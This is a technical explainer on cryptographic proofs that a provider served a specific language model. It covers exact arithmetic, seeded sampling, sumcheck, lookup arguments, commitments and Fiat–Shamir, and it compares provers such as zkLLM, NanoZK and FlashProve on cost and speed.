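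| Method | Changes that no longer affect the result | Slowdown for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, first version | Batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens |
| Detent | Batch size, reuse of stored results | 4–17% more time per token |
| LLM-42 | Batch size, for chosen requests | About 2% with one such request in eleven |
| ReproFuse | GPU type and batch sizes up to 64, in linear layers | Matrix multiplications 2.4 times (writing) to 5.6 times (reading the prompt) slower than on tensor cores |
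| Recording conditions and emulating the GPU | None; the verifier recreates the original conditions | Only the record-keeping |

### Replacing decimals with whole numbers

Repeatable floating-point arithmetic is enough for an auditor who reruns the model, but it is awkward to prove. Each addition involves comparing exponents, shifting digits and rounding, and a proof has to cover every step. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, which also have the same sum in any order. Providers therefore usually quantise the model, replacing its decimal numbers with integers at a fixed scale.

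At a scale of 256, the weight 0.7 becomes 0.7 × 256 = 179.2, which rounds to 179, and an input of 1.5 becomes 384. Their product is 179 × 384 = 68,736, but its scale is now 256 × 256, so the company has to divide by 256 before the next layer, which gives 268.5. The relation needs a rule for such ties, because 268 and 269 are different answers and only one can satisfy the relation. If the rule is to round up, the result is 269, which represents about 1.0508, compared with the exact product of 1.05.

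To prove the division, the company adds 128 (for the rounding) and supplies a quotient q and a remainder r such that 68,736 + 128 = 256q + r. The relation must require r to be between 0 and 255, because otherwise the company could choose any q and adjust r to fit.

The relation must also specify when to round. If a layer adds two of these products, rounding each one first gives 269 + 269 = 538. Adding first gives 137,472, and dividing by 256 gives 537. Rounding once at the end is more accurate and takes fewer steps to prove, but the running total gets larger. Proof systems compute modulo a prime number, so a total that is too large wraps around. A sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers stays below 70 million. With 16-bit numbers it can exceed 4 trillion, far too large for a system whose prime is around 2 billion.

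The scale is also a compromise. Suppose 8-bit integers from −127 to 127 must cover a layer whose largest absolute value is 100. Each step is worth about 0.79, so values between about −0.39 and 0.39 round to zero. A finer scale preserves small values but needs larger integers, which usually increase the computation needed for the proof.

Some functions have no simple formula in whole numbers. One is softmax, which turns scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing each e^zᵢ by the sum of them all. Attention uses it to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. A provider can compute it from a table:

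1. Subtract the largest score from all the scores, which doesn't change the result. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0, −1 and −2.
2. Look up e^z for each in a public table of rounded values. At a scale of 256, the entries are 256, 94 and 35.
3. Divide each entry by their sum, 385, and return to the scale of 256. This gives 170, 63 and 23.

The exact values at that scale are about 170.3, 62.7 and 23.0, so the table works well here. The proof has to show that each value came from the table, which it does using a technique called a lookup argument. Large tables can be split, because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. Two tables of 256 entries can replace one of 65,536, but this requires an extra multiplication and rounding.

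The same table fails on a long text. If 10,000 earlier tokens all have equal scores, each should get a weight of 1/10,000. At a scale of 256, each weight becomes 0.026, which rounds to zero, so the model would ignore the whole text. At a scale of 65,536, each weight rounds from 6.55 to 7, and the weights add up to 1.07 instead of 1. A test on short prompts would not reveal either error.

### Sampling and the choice of seed

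Exact arithmetic fixes the probabilities of the next token, but most services then pick a token at random. The simplest way to make this choice provable is to allow only greedy decoding, with a rule for ties such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Each input then has only one possible reply, which also makes an auditor's tests more informative, since a prompt that passes once will pass every time. However, greedy replies may read differently from the sampled ones customers are used to.

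The alternative is to compute the randomness from a seed, a number that both sides can later check. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode adds noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. In the standard form of this method, the noise is −ln(−ln u), where u is a number between 0 and 1 that a public function computes from the seed. Over many seeds, each token is chosen in proportion to its probability, but any one seed always gives the same choice.

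Fixing the random seed does little to make sampled runs repeatable unless the arithmetic is fixed too. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that rounding noise changes token probabilities noticeably when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, where the outcome of sampling is uncertain. When Xin and colleagues fixed both the seed and the arithmetic, sampled runs of models as large as Llama-3.1-70B repeated bit for bit.

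The company must not be free to choose the seed after it has seen the request. If a reply that favours one drug has a probability of one in 1,000, a company that tries 1,000 seeds has a 63% chance of finding it, and the proof for that reply would be valid. Letting the customer choose has the opposite problem, because a customer could search for a seed that produces a bad reply and then present it as typical. The usual solution in cryptography is for both to contribute:

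1. The company picks a random number and sends the clinic a commitment to it.
2. The clinic sends its request with a random number of its own.
3. A public function combines the two numbers into the seed, and the proof shows that the company used the number it had committed to.

Neither side can steer the result as long as the other picks its number at random. The company can still see the reply first and claim the server failed, which is another reason for the clinic to count refusals.

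### Whether the proved model is the tested one

In spring, the auditor probably tested replies from a bfloat16 model with ordinary sampling, but a proof in June might concern an integer model with greedy decoding. The two models' weights come from the same training, but their replies will often differ. If quantisation shifts the margins between tokens by 0.1 nats, Cooper and colleagues' formula gives about a 92% chance of at least one change in a 500-token reply. The real shift depends on the scale and the model. Cankaya compared several causes of numerical differences, including GPU type and batch size, and found that number format and precision had the largest effect.

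The integer model can word its advice differently from the original without making it worse, but nearly equal average scores are not enough to carry over a bound on rare failures. Suppose the original model gives dangerous advice on fewer than 0.1% of records, and on at most 1% of records one version's advice is dangerous and the other's is not. The integer model's failure rate could then be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the original bound. To show that the two differ in this way on fewer than 0.1% of records, the auditor would need about 3,000 paired comparisons with no differences. Testing the integer model directly takes no more work, so the auditor should do that instead, using the same scale, tables and decoding rule that the proof will use.

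The company then also has to serve the integer model, because if it serves the bfloat16 version and proves the integer one, the reply in the proof will often differ from the reply the clinic received. It could instead prove only that each token of the original reply was close to the integer model's first choice, but this leaves the company some freedom to choose the words.

A third option is to prove the GPU's own arithmetic, so that the tested, served and proved models are all the same. Tensor cores already do part of their work in integers, which makes this more plausible. In the hardware model behind Cankaya's emulator, they shift the products to a common scale, cut off the excess bits and add the results as integers. A relation could describe those steps exactly, though it would be longer than the one for a quantised model. Badash and colleagues leave the connection to proof systems for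 future work.

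## Turning a model's computation into a proof

Once the arithmetic is exact, A(W, x) = y is a long list of integer operations. To prove them for one layer of a language model, the prover usually does the following:

1. It commits to the weights, once for all later replies.
2. It runs the layer and records every intermediate value as an element of a finite field.
3. It proves the matrix products.
4. It proves the non-linear functions, such as softmax.
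5. It opens the commitments at a few random points, to show that it used the committed weights.
6. It replaces the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function, which turns the exchange into a single message.

The finite field is usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic modulo a prime p. Negative numbers go at the top of the range, so −1 becomes 100 if p is 101. Nearly all the arithmetic in a layer is in the matrix products, which are much easier to check than to compute.

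### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple check in 1977. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a prover claims that the last entry is 51. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and works modulo 101:

- B times r is (28, 38), and A times that is (104, 236), which is (3, 34) modulo 101.
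- The claimed product times r is (104, 239), which is (3, 37).

The results differ, so the verifier knows the claim is false without multiplying A by B. For any vector (r₁, r₂), the two results differ by (0, r₂), so the check misses the error only if r₂ is 0, which happens with probability 1/101.

The same bound holds for every wrong product. If an entry is wrong, the errors in its row cancel for only one value of the coordinate of r that multiplies that entry, whatever the other coordinates are. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. Freivalds' check takes three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications.

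The verifier must choose r after the prover has stated the product. A prover who knew in advance that r was (2, 3) could change the second row from (43, 50) to (46, 48) and still pass the check.

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to have both matrices. In a language model, one of them usually contains the secret weights.

### Sumcheck, round by round

The verifier can shrink the claim further by choosing random multipliers for the rows as well as the columns, which reduces the whole product to one number. If A and B share an inner dimension of 4,096, that number should equal a sum of 4,096 terms, each the product of a number derived from A and one derived from B.

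The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990, proves such a sum without making the verifier add it up. Take 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70, again modulo 101. The four positions are numbered in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, with digits x₁ and x₂. Two polynomials then reproduce the lists:

- a(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ gives 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- b(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 2x₁ + x₂ gives 5, 6, 7 and 8.

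The polynomials also have values at other points. For example, a(10, 4) is 25. The protocol uses these extra values to catch errors:

1. The prover adds up a × b over both values of x₂, leaves x₁ as a variable z, and sends the result, g₁(z) = 17 + 28z + 8z². The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. It then picks a random number, say 10, and computes g₁(10) = 1,097, which is 87 modulo 101. The claim is now that the two terms with x₁ = 10 add up to 87.
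2. The prover sends g₂(z) = 20 + 46z + z² for those two terms. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 20 + 67 = 87, picks another random number, say 4, and computes g₂(4) = 220, which is 18.
3. The verifier checks that a(10, 4) × b(10, 4) = 25 × 29 = 725, which is also 18 modulo 101.

A prover who claims that the sum is 71 has to send a false polynomial in the first round, because the true one gives 70. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two points, so the random number has at most a 2/101 chance of turning the false claim into a true one. The second round gives the prover another chance of at most 2/101, so the false sum is accepted with probability at most 4/101.

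Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The verifier receives 36 coefficients, and the error is at most 24/p. The random multipliers add an error of about the same size. If p is a 31-bit prime, about 2.1 billion, then 24/p is about one in 89 million. This is far too high for a proof that should have an error of 2^-100 or less, especially since a model contains hundreds of matrix products.

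A larger prime would fix this, but calculations with 31-bit numbers are faster. Many systems therefore keep the model's data in the small field and draw only the random challenges from an extension of it. An extension of degree 4 treats four 31-bit numbers as one, with a fixed rule for multiplication, just as the complex numbers treat pairs of real numbers as single numbers. This gives about 2^124 possible challenges and reduces the sumcheck error to about 2^-119.

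### A transformer layer as a chain of claims

Nearly all language models are transformers, made of layers that combine attention with a feed-forward step. This table shows the steps of the computation in a typical layer.

| Operation | What it does | How the prover handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Rescales each token's numbers | Arithmetic, with a table for the inverse square root |
| Queries, keys and values | Multiplies the result by three weight matrices | Sumcheck |
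| Scores | Multiplies queries by keys | Sumcheck |
| Softmax | Turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 | Lookups and division |
| Attention output | Combines the values in these shares and multiplies by a weight matrix | Sumcheck |
| Feed-forward step | Multiplies by a weight matrix, applies GELU, multiplies by another | Sumcheck and lookups |
| Residual connections | Add a step's input to its output | Addition |
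| Rounding | Returns each result to the fixed scale | Range checks by lookup |

The verifier sees the model's input and output, but not what happens in between. The GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, who published it in 2008, proves the layers backwards from the output. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe how neural-network provers use it. They write the computation as a circuit in which every gate adds or multiplies two earlier values. If V(z) is the output of gate z, and U(b) and U(c) are values from the layer before, then in a slightly simplified form:

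V(z) = Σ over b, c of [ add(z, b, c) × (U(b) + U(c)) + mult(z, b, c) × U(b) × U(c) ]

The selectors add and mult describe the wiring. If gate 3 multiplies values 5 and 6, then mult(3, 5, 6) is 1 and all other selectors for gate 3 are 0, so the sum reduces to U(5) × U(6). The verifier starts with a claim about V at a random point. Since the equation is a sum, sumcheck can replace that claim with claims about U at two random points, and a random combination merges these into one. The process then repeats for the previous layer.

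In the feed-forward step, for instance, the output is the GELU values multiplied by a weight matrix. Sumcheck reduces a claim about the output to one claim about the GELU values and another about the weights. The prover proves the claim about the weights by opening the commitment. A lookup argument links the GELU values to the function's inputs, and another sumcheck checks the matrix product that produced those inputs. The last claim is about the input to the model, and the verifier can check it directly.

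In its pure form, GKR requires the prover to commit only to the inputs and weights, because each claim about an intermediate value reduces to a claim about earlier ones. For neural networks, the prover must also commit to helper values, such as remainders, to handle rounding and non-linear functions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies the size of the witness as one of the main reasons proofs take so many computing resources. The witness includes every intermediate value, every lookup and the number of times each table entry occurs.

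The sumcheck messages would also leak information. In the example above, the verifier learned that certain combinations of the entries equal 17, 28 and 8. If the entries were secret weights, each proof would give the verifier a few equations about them, and enough proofs would reveal all the weights. A zero-knowledge version hides the messages by adding random polynomials that the prover has committed to.

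### Lookups for softmax and GELU

GELU is a smooth alternative to replacing negative numbers with zero. It multiplies each number by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that number, so GELU(1) is about 0.841. Computing this probability from additions and multiplications would take many steps, so the prover uses a public table of all permitted input-output pairs and shows that every pair it used is in the table. At a scale of 256, where 1 is stored as 256, the table would pair 256 with 215.

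One common method uses fractions. Take three entries from the table of exponentials at a scale of 256: (0, 256), (−1, 94) and (−2, 35). The model looks up 0 once and −1 twice. The proof then works as follows:

1. The prover commits to the pairs it used and to the counts 1, 2 and 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number β and turns each pair (u, v) into a single number, u + βv. Call the results t₁, t₂ and t₃ for the table, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the model's lookups.
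3. The verifier picks another random number X, and the prover shows that 1/(X − q₁) + 1/(X − q₂) + 1/(X − q₃) = 1/(X − t₁) + 2/(X − t₂) + 0/(X − t₃).

If the prover used the false pair (−1, 95), the left side would almost certainly contain a fraction that no choice of counts on the right could match. The two sides would then be equal for only a few values of X. Since both sides are sums, sumcheck can prove the equation.

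A proof for softmax combines several of these tools. The prover first shows that it subtracted the largest score by proving that no resulting score is positive and at least one is zero. It then proves the lookups, the sum and each division. In the earlier example with a total of 385, the first share was 170. The prover can show this with 65,536 + 192 = 385 × 170 + 278, together with a range check that the remainder, 278, is between 0 and 384. The 192 is for rounding. A range check is a lookup in a table of permitted numbers.

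A layer can need tens of millions of lookups. Suppose it has a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 16,384 and 32 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. For a text of 1,024 tokens, softmax requires about 16.8 million exponentials, because each head compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens. GELU is applied to another 16.8 million numbers. A false set of pairs can pass for at most about as many values of X as there are lookups and table entries combined. In a 31-bit field, the chance that it passes is therefore up to about one in 64. An extension of degree 4 lowers this chance to about 2^-99, and one of degree 5 to about 2^-130.

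Larger tables make the results more accurate. *NanoZK* uses tables with 65,536 entries for each function. According to *NanoZK*, zkLLM, an influential system from 2024, used tables with 256. *NanoZK*'s table for the exponentials in softmax covers inputs from −8 to 8. The average relative error for GELU was 0.026%, and the tables changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, by less than 0.0001. A prover also needs a rule for inputs outside the table's range. Without one, an unusual prompt could produce a value with no entry, and an honest company would be unable to prove its reply.

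### Committing to the weights and opening the commitment

At the end of sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of the weight polynomial at a random point, such as b(10, 4) in the example. A polynomial commitment lets the prover reveal this one value and prove that it is consistent with the committed weights.

One way to do this uses points on an elliptic curve, which anyone can add together or multiply by whole numbers. Given public points G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ and H, the company can commit to its weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ by publishing w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ + rH, where r is a random number that hides the weights. Finding other weights that give the same result would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, for which there is no known feasible method on ordinary computers.

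A hash-based commitment starts with an error-correcting code, which expands the list of weights so that any two different lists disagree in a large share of the expanded positions. The company then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment. The verifier asks for entries at random positions and checks them against the commitment. For a tree with 2^28 entries, each answer comes with 28 hashes, or 896 bytes. A hundred answers take up about 90 KB, and a proof may need answers from many trees.

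| | KZG, with elliptic curves | Inner-product argument, with elliptic curves | Hash functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Requires a secret number that nobody may keep | No secret | No secret |
| Typical size of an opening | About 1 KB or less | A few KB | Often 100 KB or more |
| Size of the field | About 256 bits | About 256 bits | Often 31 to 64 bits |
| Expected to resist quantum computers | No | No | Yes |

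In KZG, named after Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg, anyone who knows the secret number from the setup can forge openings. Usually many participants each contribute part of this number, and the setup is safe if at least one of them deletes their part. The inner-product argument needs no secret, but checking it takes more work as the committed data grows.

A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and open an elliptic-curve commitment to different weights. This would let a company forge new proofs, but proofs the clinic had already received and dated would remain trustworthy. The random term rH would still hide the weights, because every possible set of weights fits the same commitment for some r.

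Xia and colleagues note that the choice of commitment scheme is largely independent of the rest of the proof, so the same sumcheck prover can work with very different schemes. They also found that, during fine-tuning, the time provers take to open commitments to fixed weights hardly changed as the text grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, so the opening time per token falls when one opening covers many tokens.

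### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

In the protocol so far, the verifier picks a random number in every round, whereas a SNARK is a single message. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover instead compute each challenge by hashing the statement, the commitments and all previous messages. In the sumcheck example, the prover hashes the statement, the commitments and g₁ to get the first challenge, then adds g₂ and hashes again to get the second. The verifier recomputes the hashes and checks every step.

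The prover cannot choose a convenient challenge, because any change to a message changes the hash unpredictably. As in the live protocol, it must therefore fix its messages before it learns the challenge. The hash must cover everything the prover has sent so far, since the prover could change any omitted part after seeing the challenge. Security also depends on the assumption that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers.

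With Fiat–Shamir, however, a dishonest prover can retry in private, varying a false message until the hash gives a challenge that lets the message pass. In a live exchange, one failed attempt would expose the fraud. In one round of sumcheck over a 31-bit field, each attempt has about a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and an ordinary computer can make a billion attempts within minutes. The extension field is therefore essential, because with 2^124 possible challenges the prover would need about 2^123 attempts.

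*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies Fiat–Shamir in ZK-DeepSeek, a version of a DeepSeek language model adapted for proofs. It also uses recursion, in which a proof shows that other proofs passed their checks. The final proof is the same size no matter how many smaller ones it covers, but the prover must also prove the verifier's computation.

### General-purpose tools and provers built for neural networks

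A company can use a circuit compiler to turn a model in a standard file format into equations for a general-purpose proof system, instead of assembling these parts itself. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* uses a compiler called ezkl on models ranging from traditional non-neural ones to small transformers.

A virtual machine for proofs is even more general. The developer writes an ordinary program and compiles it for a simple processor, and the prover shows that every instruction was executed correctly. This suits code with many small steps and decisions, such as the program that splits text into tokens. It is very inefficient for a matrix product, because the prover must cover not only each multiplication but also the instructions that fetch the numbers, store the result and move to the next position.

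Provers built for neural networks reduce their work mainly by handling matrix products more efficiently. A circuit that represents every multiplication in a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices has about 69 billion multiplication gates. With sumcheck, the company still computes the product in the usual way, but the extra work of proving it grows only with the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix. In *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Qu, Guo and colleagues designed a similar shortcut for convolutions, the main operation in many image models. Their prover took about 10 times as long as running the model on an ordinary processor, and they report that general-purpose systems typically take over 1,000 times as long.

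Under the specialised approach, a new kind of layer may need a new protocol, which requires its own security proof and could introduce new mistakes. A compiler already supports many operations, and developers can reuse it for the next model. In *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise. They represent a network as a graph of matrix operations and give every type of operation the same interface, so that developers can combine them freely. A recursive proof then compresses the result and hides the graph. This keeps the architecture secret, whereas most other systems publish it.

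### One layer at a time or the whole reply at once

zkLLM proved a single forward pass of models with up to 13 billion parameters. It used sumcheck for the matrix products, its own lookup argument for the non-linear functions and a special protocol for attention. The proof was smaller than 200 KB, and it showed that these methods could handle models with billions of parameters. But the clinic needs a proof for a whole reply, which takes many forward passes.

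Proving each pass separately repeats a lot of work. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the 500 passes would process 624,750 token positions. In a language model, each position depends only on itself and earlier ones, so once the reply is complete, the company can run the model once over the prompt and the first 499 tokens of the reply. This run processes 1,499 positions and gives the scores for every token of the reply. With greedy decoding, the prover then shows for each token in the reply that no other token scored higher.

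*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind. Xia and colleagues list it as proving whole sequences for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Gemma 3 (270 million parameters). The company can't start the main proof until the reply is complete. It must also use arithmetic that gives the same results in one long pass as in 500 short ones, or a reply it generated honestly could fail the check.

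*NanoZK* splits the computation by layer, with separate proofs for the attention and feed-forward parts. Proofs for adjacent layers refer to the same commitment to the values passed between them, which stops the company from, for example, giving layer 6 an input that differs from the output of layer 5. A chain of hashes keeps the layers in order, with each hash covering the previous hash, the next commitment and the layer's number. The soundness errors add up, but the total for 32 layers is only about 3 × 10^-37.

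Each part has a proof of about 3.5 KB, so a 12-layer model needs about 83 KB of proofs. Several machines can work on different layers, and none needs enough memory for the whole model. *NanoZK* uses the inner-product argument, which requires no secret setup but would not resist quantum computers. The largest complete layer it measured had a width of 128, and its figures for GPT-2, which has a width of 768, are projections.

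*NanoZK* also suggests that an auditor with limited resources could check only the layers that affect the output most. For GPT-2, with half the work of a full check, these layers covered 65% of the model's estimated sensitivity to changes, compared with 54% for layers picked at random. Checking only some layers gives up most of the guarantee. If the company knows that nobody will check layer 7, it can replace that layer's output with values that lead to the reply it wants, and all the other proofs will still pass. Even if the auditor picks half the layers at random and keeps the choice secret, a single false layer will go unchecked half the time. The clinic would have to check every layer for any reply it relies on.

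Sanjaya and colleagues split proofs to make better use of large machines. They started from zkGPT, which Qu, Sun and colleagues developed for language models. zkGPT combines many of the model's layers into one circuit layer and makes a single proof. On a machine with 192 processor cores, using more than 16 threads did not make it faster, because the threads were waiting for data from memory. Proving 256 tokens of GPT-2 instead of 64 also raised its peak memory use from 241 GB to 532 GB.

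zkComposer divides the work by layers and also by positions in the text. The prover first commits to the values at every boundary, which it has to do in order. After that, it can make all the partial proofs at the same time. Neighbouring proofs share the commitment at their boundary, so they must agree on the values there without any extra linking proof. Sharing a commitment means opening it more often, which could leak information. The public architecture fixes the number of openings, so the prover can add enough randomness in advance to hide the values.

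With both kinds of division, zkComposer produced proofs for GPT-2 up to 6.8 times faster than zkGPT on the same machine. Making the partial proofs one after another instead reduced peak memory use by up to 8.1 times. A company cannot get the full speedup and the full memory saving together, because proofs made in parallel all need memory at once. The prover must also commit to the boundary values, a step that a single GKR proof could avoid.

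### FlashProve and models with many experts

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It combines hash-based commitments with proofs made after the model replies. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes it as an interactive oracle proof that hash functions turn into a single message. The prover in an interactive oracle proof sends long messages, and the verifier reads only a few random positions in each. The Merkle trees make these short reads possible, and Fiat–Shamir replaces the verifier's random choices with hash outputs. FlashProve requires no secret setup and should resist quantum computers. However, each proof is almost 19 MB, about 100 times the maximum proof size reported for zkLLM.

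FlashProve's test model, Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts. In some of its layers, a small network called a router sends each token to one of 128 alternative sets of weights, the experts, while one further expert handles every token. As a result, each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, explains how FlashProve takes advantage of this:

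1. Before serving any requests, the company encodes all the weights and publishes a commitment to them.
2. For each request, it records the matrix products, the rounding and the non-linear functions, but only for the experts that the model used.
3. The proof shows that the recorded steps follow the rules, that they used the committed weights and that the router picked the right experts.

The check on the router is necessary because a company that could pick the experts itself would have 128 options for each token in every such layer, and could search for a combination that gives the reply it wants. The proof does not reveal which experts ran, since this could give away information about the model, but the architecture remains public.

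One GPU with 80 GB of memory can make the proofs, although the weights alone take up about 232 GB. According to Pogorelec, the software keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the GPU about one layer at a time. It can process up to 64 requests together. Requests in a batch share the random positions at which the verifier inspects the committed weights, so the company prepares its answers to these inspections only once per batch. Batching greatly increases the number of tokens the company can prove per second, but each request has to wait for the whole batch.

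A clinic that uses the service downloads about 6.5 MB once, including the commitment, and then one proof for each request. The same preparation covers roughly 16 million requests. The prompt and reply together can have at most 1,024 tokens, which is too short for many patient records. The proof arrives minutes after the reply, so 孙 notes that a user may receive a tampered reply before anyone can detect it, and that a late proof cannot undo a leak that has already happened. For medication advice, the clinic could hold each draft until its proof has passed. A chat service that shows each word as the model generates it could only warn its users afterwards.

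## What a proof costs and which models can be proved today

A company that offers proofs needs computing time and memory to produce them, and its customers have to download and check them. The table lists the main resource requirements, with figures for FlashProve from Pogorelec and Razzaq. Anthropic ran the prover on one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores.

| Cost | Who pays | How often | FlashProve |
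|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | Company | Once per commitment | About 39 minutes |
| Proving | Company | Every request | About 9.3 seconds of GPU time for 1,024 tokens |
| Memory | Company | While proving | An 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory |
| Proof size | Both | Every request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking | Customer | Every request | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

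The 9.3 seconds is the average per request in a batch of 24, which takes about 223 seconds. A request proved on its own takes about 59 seconds. Batching cuts the average proving time per request to about a sixth, but the customer waits almost four times as long. Using 24 threads barely speeds up the customer's check of a single proof, so a clinic with many proofs can get through them faster by checking 24 at once, with one thread each.

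The choice of commitment scheme also shifts the burden between prover and verifier. When Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with different schemes, switching from elliptic curves to hash functions made the proof about seven times larger but cut proving time from about 14 seconds to 9 and checking time from about 6 seconds to 2.4. The two versions also used different fields, which may explain part of the difference. *NanoZK*, by contrast, has tiny proofs but a slow prover. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of published figures from August 2026, cites *NanoZK*'s projection of about 68 seconds per block at GPT-2's width, or nearly 14 minutes for the model's 12 blocks.

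### Where the time and memory go

AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk, but a prover works with field elements of 31 to 256 bits. A 256-bit number fills eight 32-bit words, so the simplest way to multiply two of them takes 64 32-bit multiplications, followed by a reduction modulo the field's prime. Xia and colleagues note that until very recently GPU provers did not use the tensor cores, the fastest part of the chip.

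The witness can also be much larger than the model. Solberg counted the intermediate values that Sable commits to for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion weights. There are 83 billion values for a text of 4,096 tokens and about 600 billion for one of 16,384 tokens, or almost 19 per weight. At four bytes each, the 600 billion values take up about 2.4 TB, while the GPU in the test had 96 GB of memory. The prover has to encode and hash all of this data. In one test that Xia and colleagues cite, a server processor took 463 seconds to commit to a single polynomial with about 1.1 GB of data and prove its value.

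In November 2026, Xia and colleagues measured how much time several provers spend on each step. With zkLLM and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, opening the commitments took the largest share of the time at 1,024 tokens (36%). At 2,048 tokens, that share fell to 26%, while the share for computing the witness rose from about 32% to 44%. Doubling the length of the text increased the total time by only 42%, because opening the commitments to the weights takes about as long for a long text as for a short one.

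This saving disappears for long texts, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens together, but 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens, the same total length.

The division of time differs in other provers. In DeepProve, opening took only 5% to 9% of the time on a GPU, and in a GKR prover tested on one transformer block, sumcheck took 80% to 85%. A step's share of the time limits how much faster hardware for that step can speed up the whole proof. If a step takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole proof becomes 1/(1 − s + s/k) times faster. Even if opening took no time, zkLLM's proof at 2,048 tokens would be only about 1.3 times faster. Chimera, a GPU prover in the review by Xia and colleagues, made sumcheck almost eight times faster but whole proofs only 1.3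 to 1.6 times faster. Xia and colleagues also tried four changes to zkLLM's software, which together reduced the time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

Memory is a harder limit than speed, because running out of it stops the proof altogether. DeepProve needed 60 GB of ordinary memory for 64 tokens of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens. Sable saves memory by working through one layer at a time and recomputing values instead of storing them, but it still ran out of memory when Solberg tried a 32,000-token text.

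### Progress from small networks to 400 billion parameters

*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compared six proof systems on simple networks made only of weight tables and basic functions. According to noze, the paper reported that one such network took 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove the run, and described the overhead as about 1,000 times, although the two timings give a ratio of 75.

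The next table shows how much provers have improved since then. It includes two newer systems from the survey by Xia and colleagues: zkAgent, which proves whole generated texts, and the prover of a startup called Attestable. The developers reported the speeds themselves.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Covers one forward pass |
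| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 21.8 seconds per forward pass | Length not stated; probably 32 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3, 270 million | Server processors | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Small models only |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Server processor | About 0.3 seconds per generated token | Small model only |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 53 tokens a second | Outsiders cannot repeat the test |
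| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion active | One H100 | About 110 tokens a second | At most 1,024 tokens per request |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Unsuitable for secret weights |

The rows are hard to compare directly because the systems prove different things on different machines. Even a single system's proving time depends on the setup. Xia and colleagues timed one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM's public code and multiplied by 32, which gave about 25 minutes for 2,048 tokens. That is nearly twice zkLLM's published time for a model almost double the size.

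Solberg roughly compares zkLLM and FlashProve by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of active parameters. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per token per active parameter, and FlashProve takes 0.56, which is 54 times less. Part of the improvement comes from newer GPUs.

Counting only active parameters makes sense for FlashProve because its prover skips the experts a request doesn't use. But a model with many experts isn't always quick to prove. Sable took 85 seconds to prove Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, and 122 seconds to prove Qwen3-32B, which uses all of them. Using fewer experts doesn't reduce the attention computation, and Sable's proof must still cover the commitment to all the weights.

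Attestable's figures would be the most attractive to customers. The company reports proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB that take at most 0.65 seconds to check, for texts of up to 16,000 tokens. However, noze found in August that the company had not named its proof system or published the field it uses, its memory needs or a soundness analysis. A prover can be fast because its proofs give a weaker guarantee, and without these details nobody outside the company can tell whether that is the case here.

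### The price of one reply

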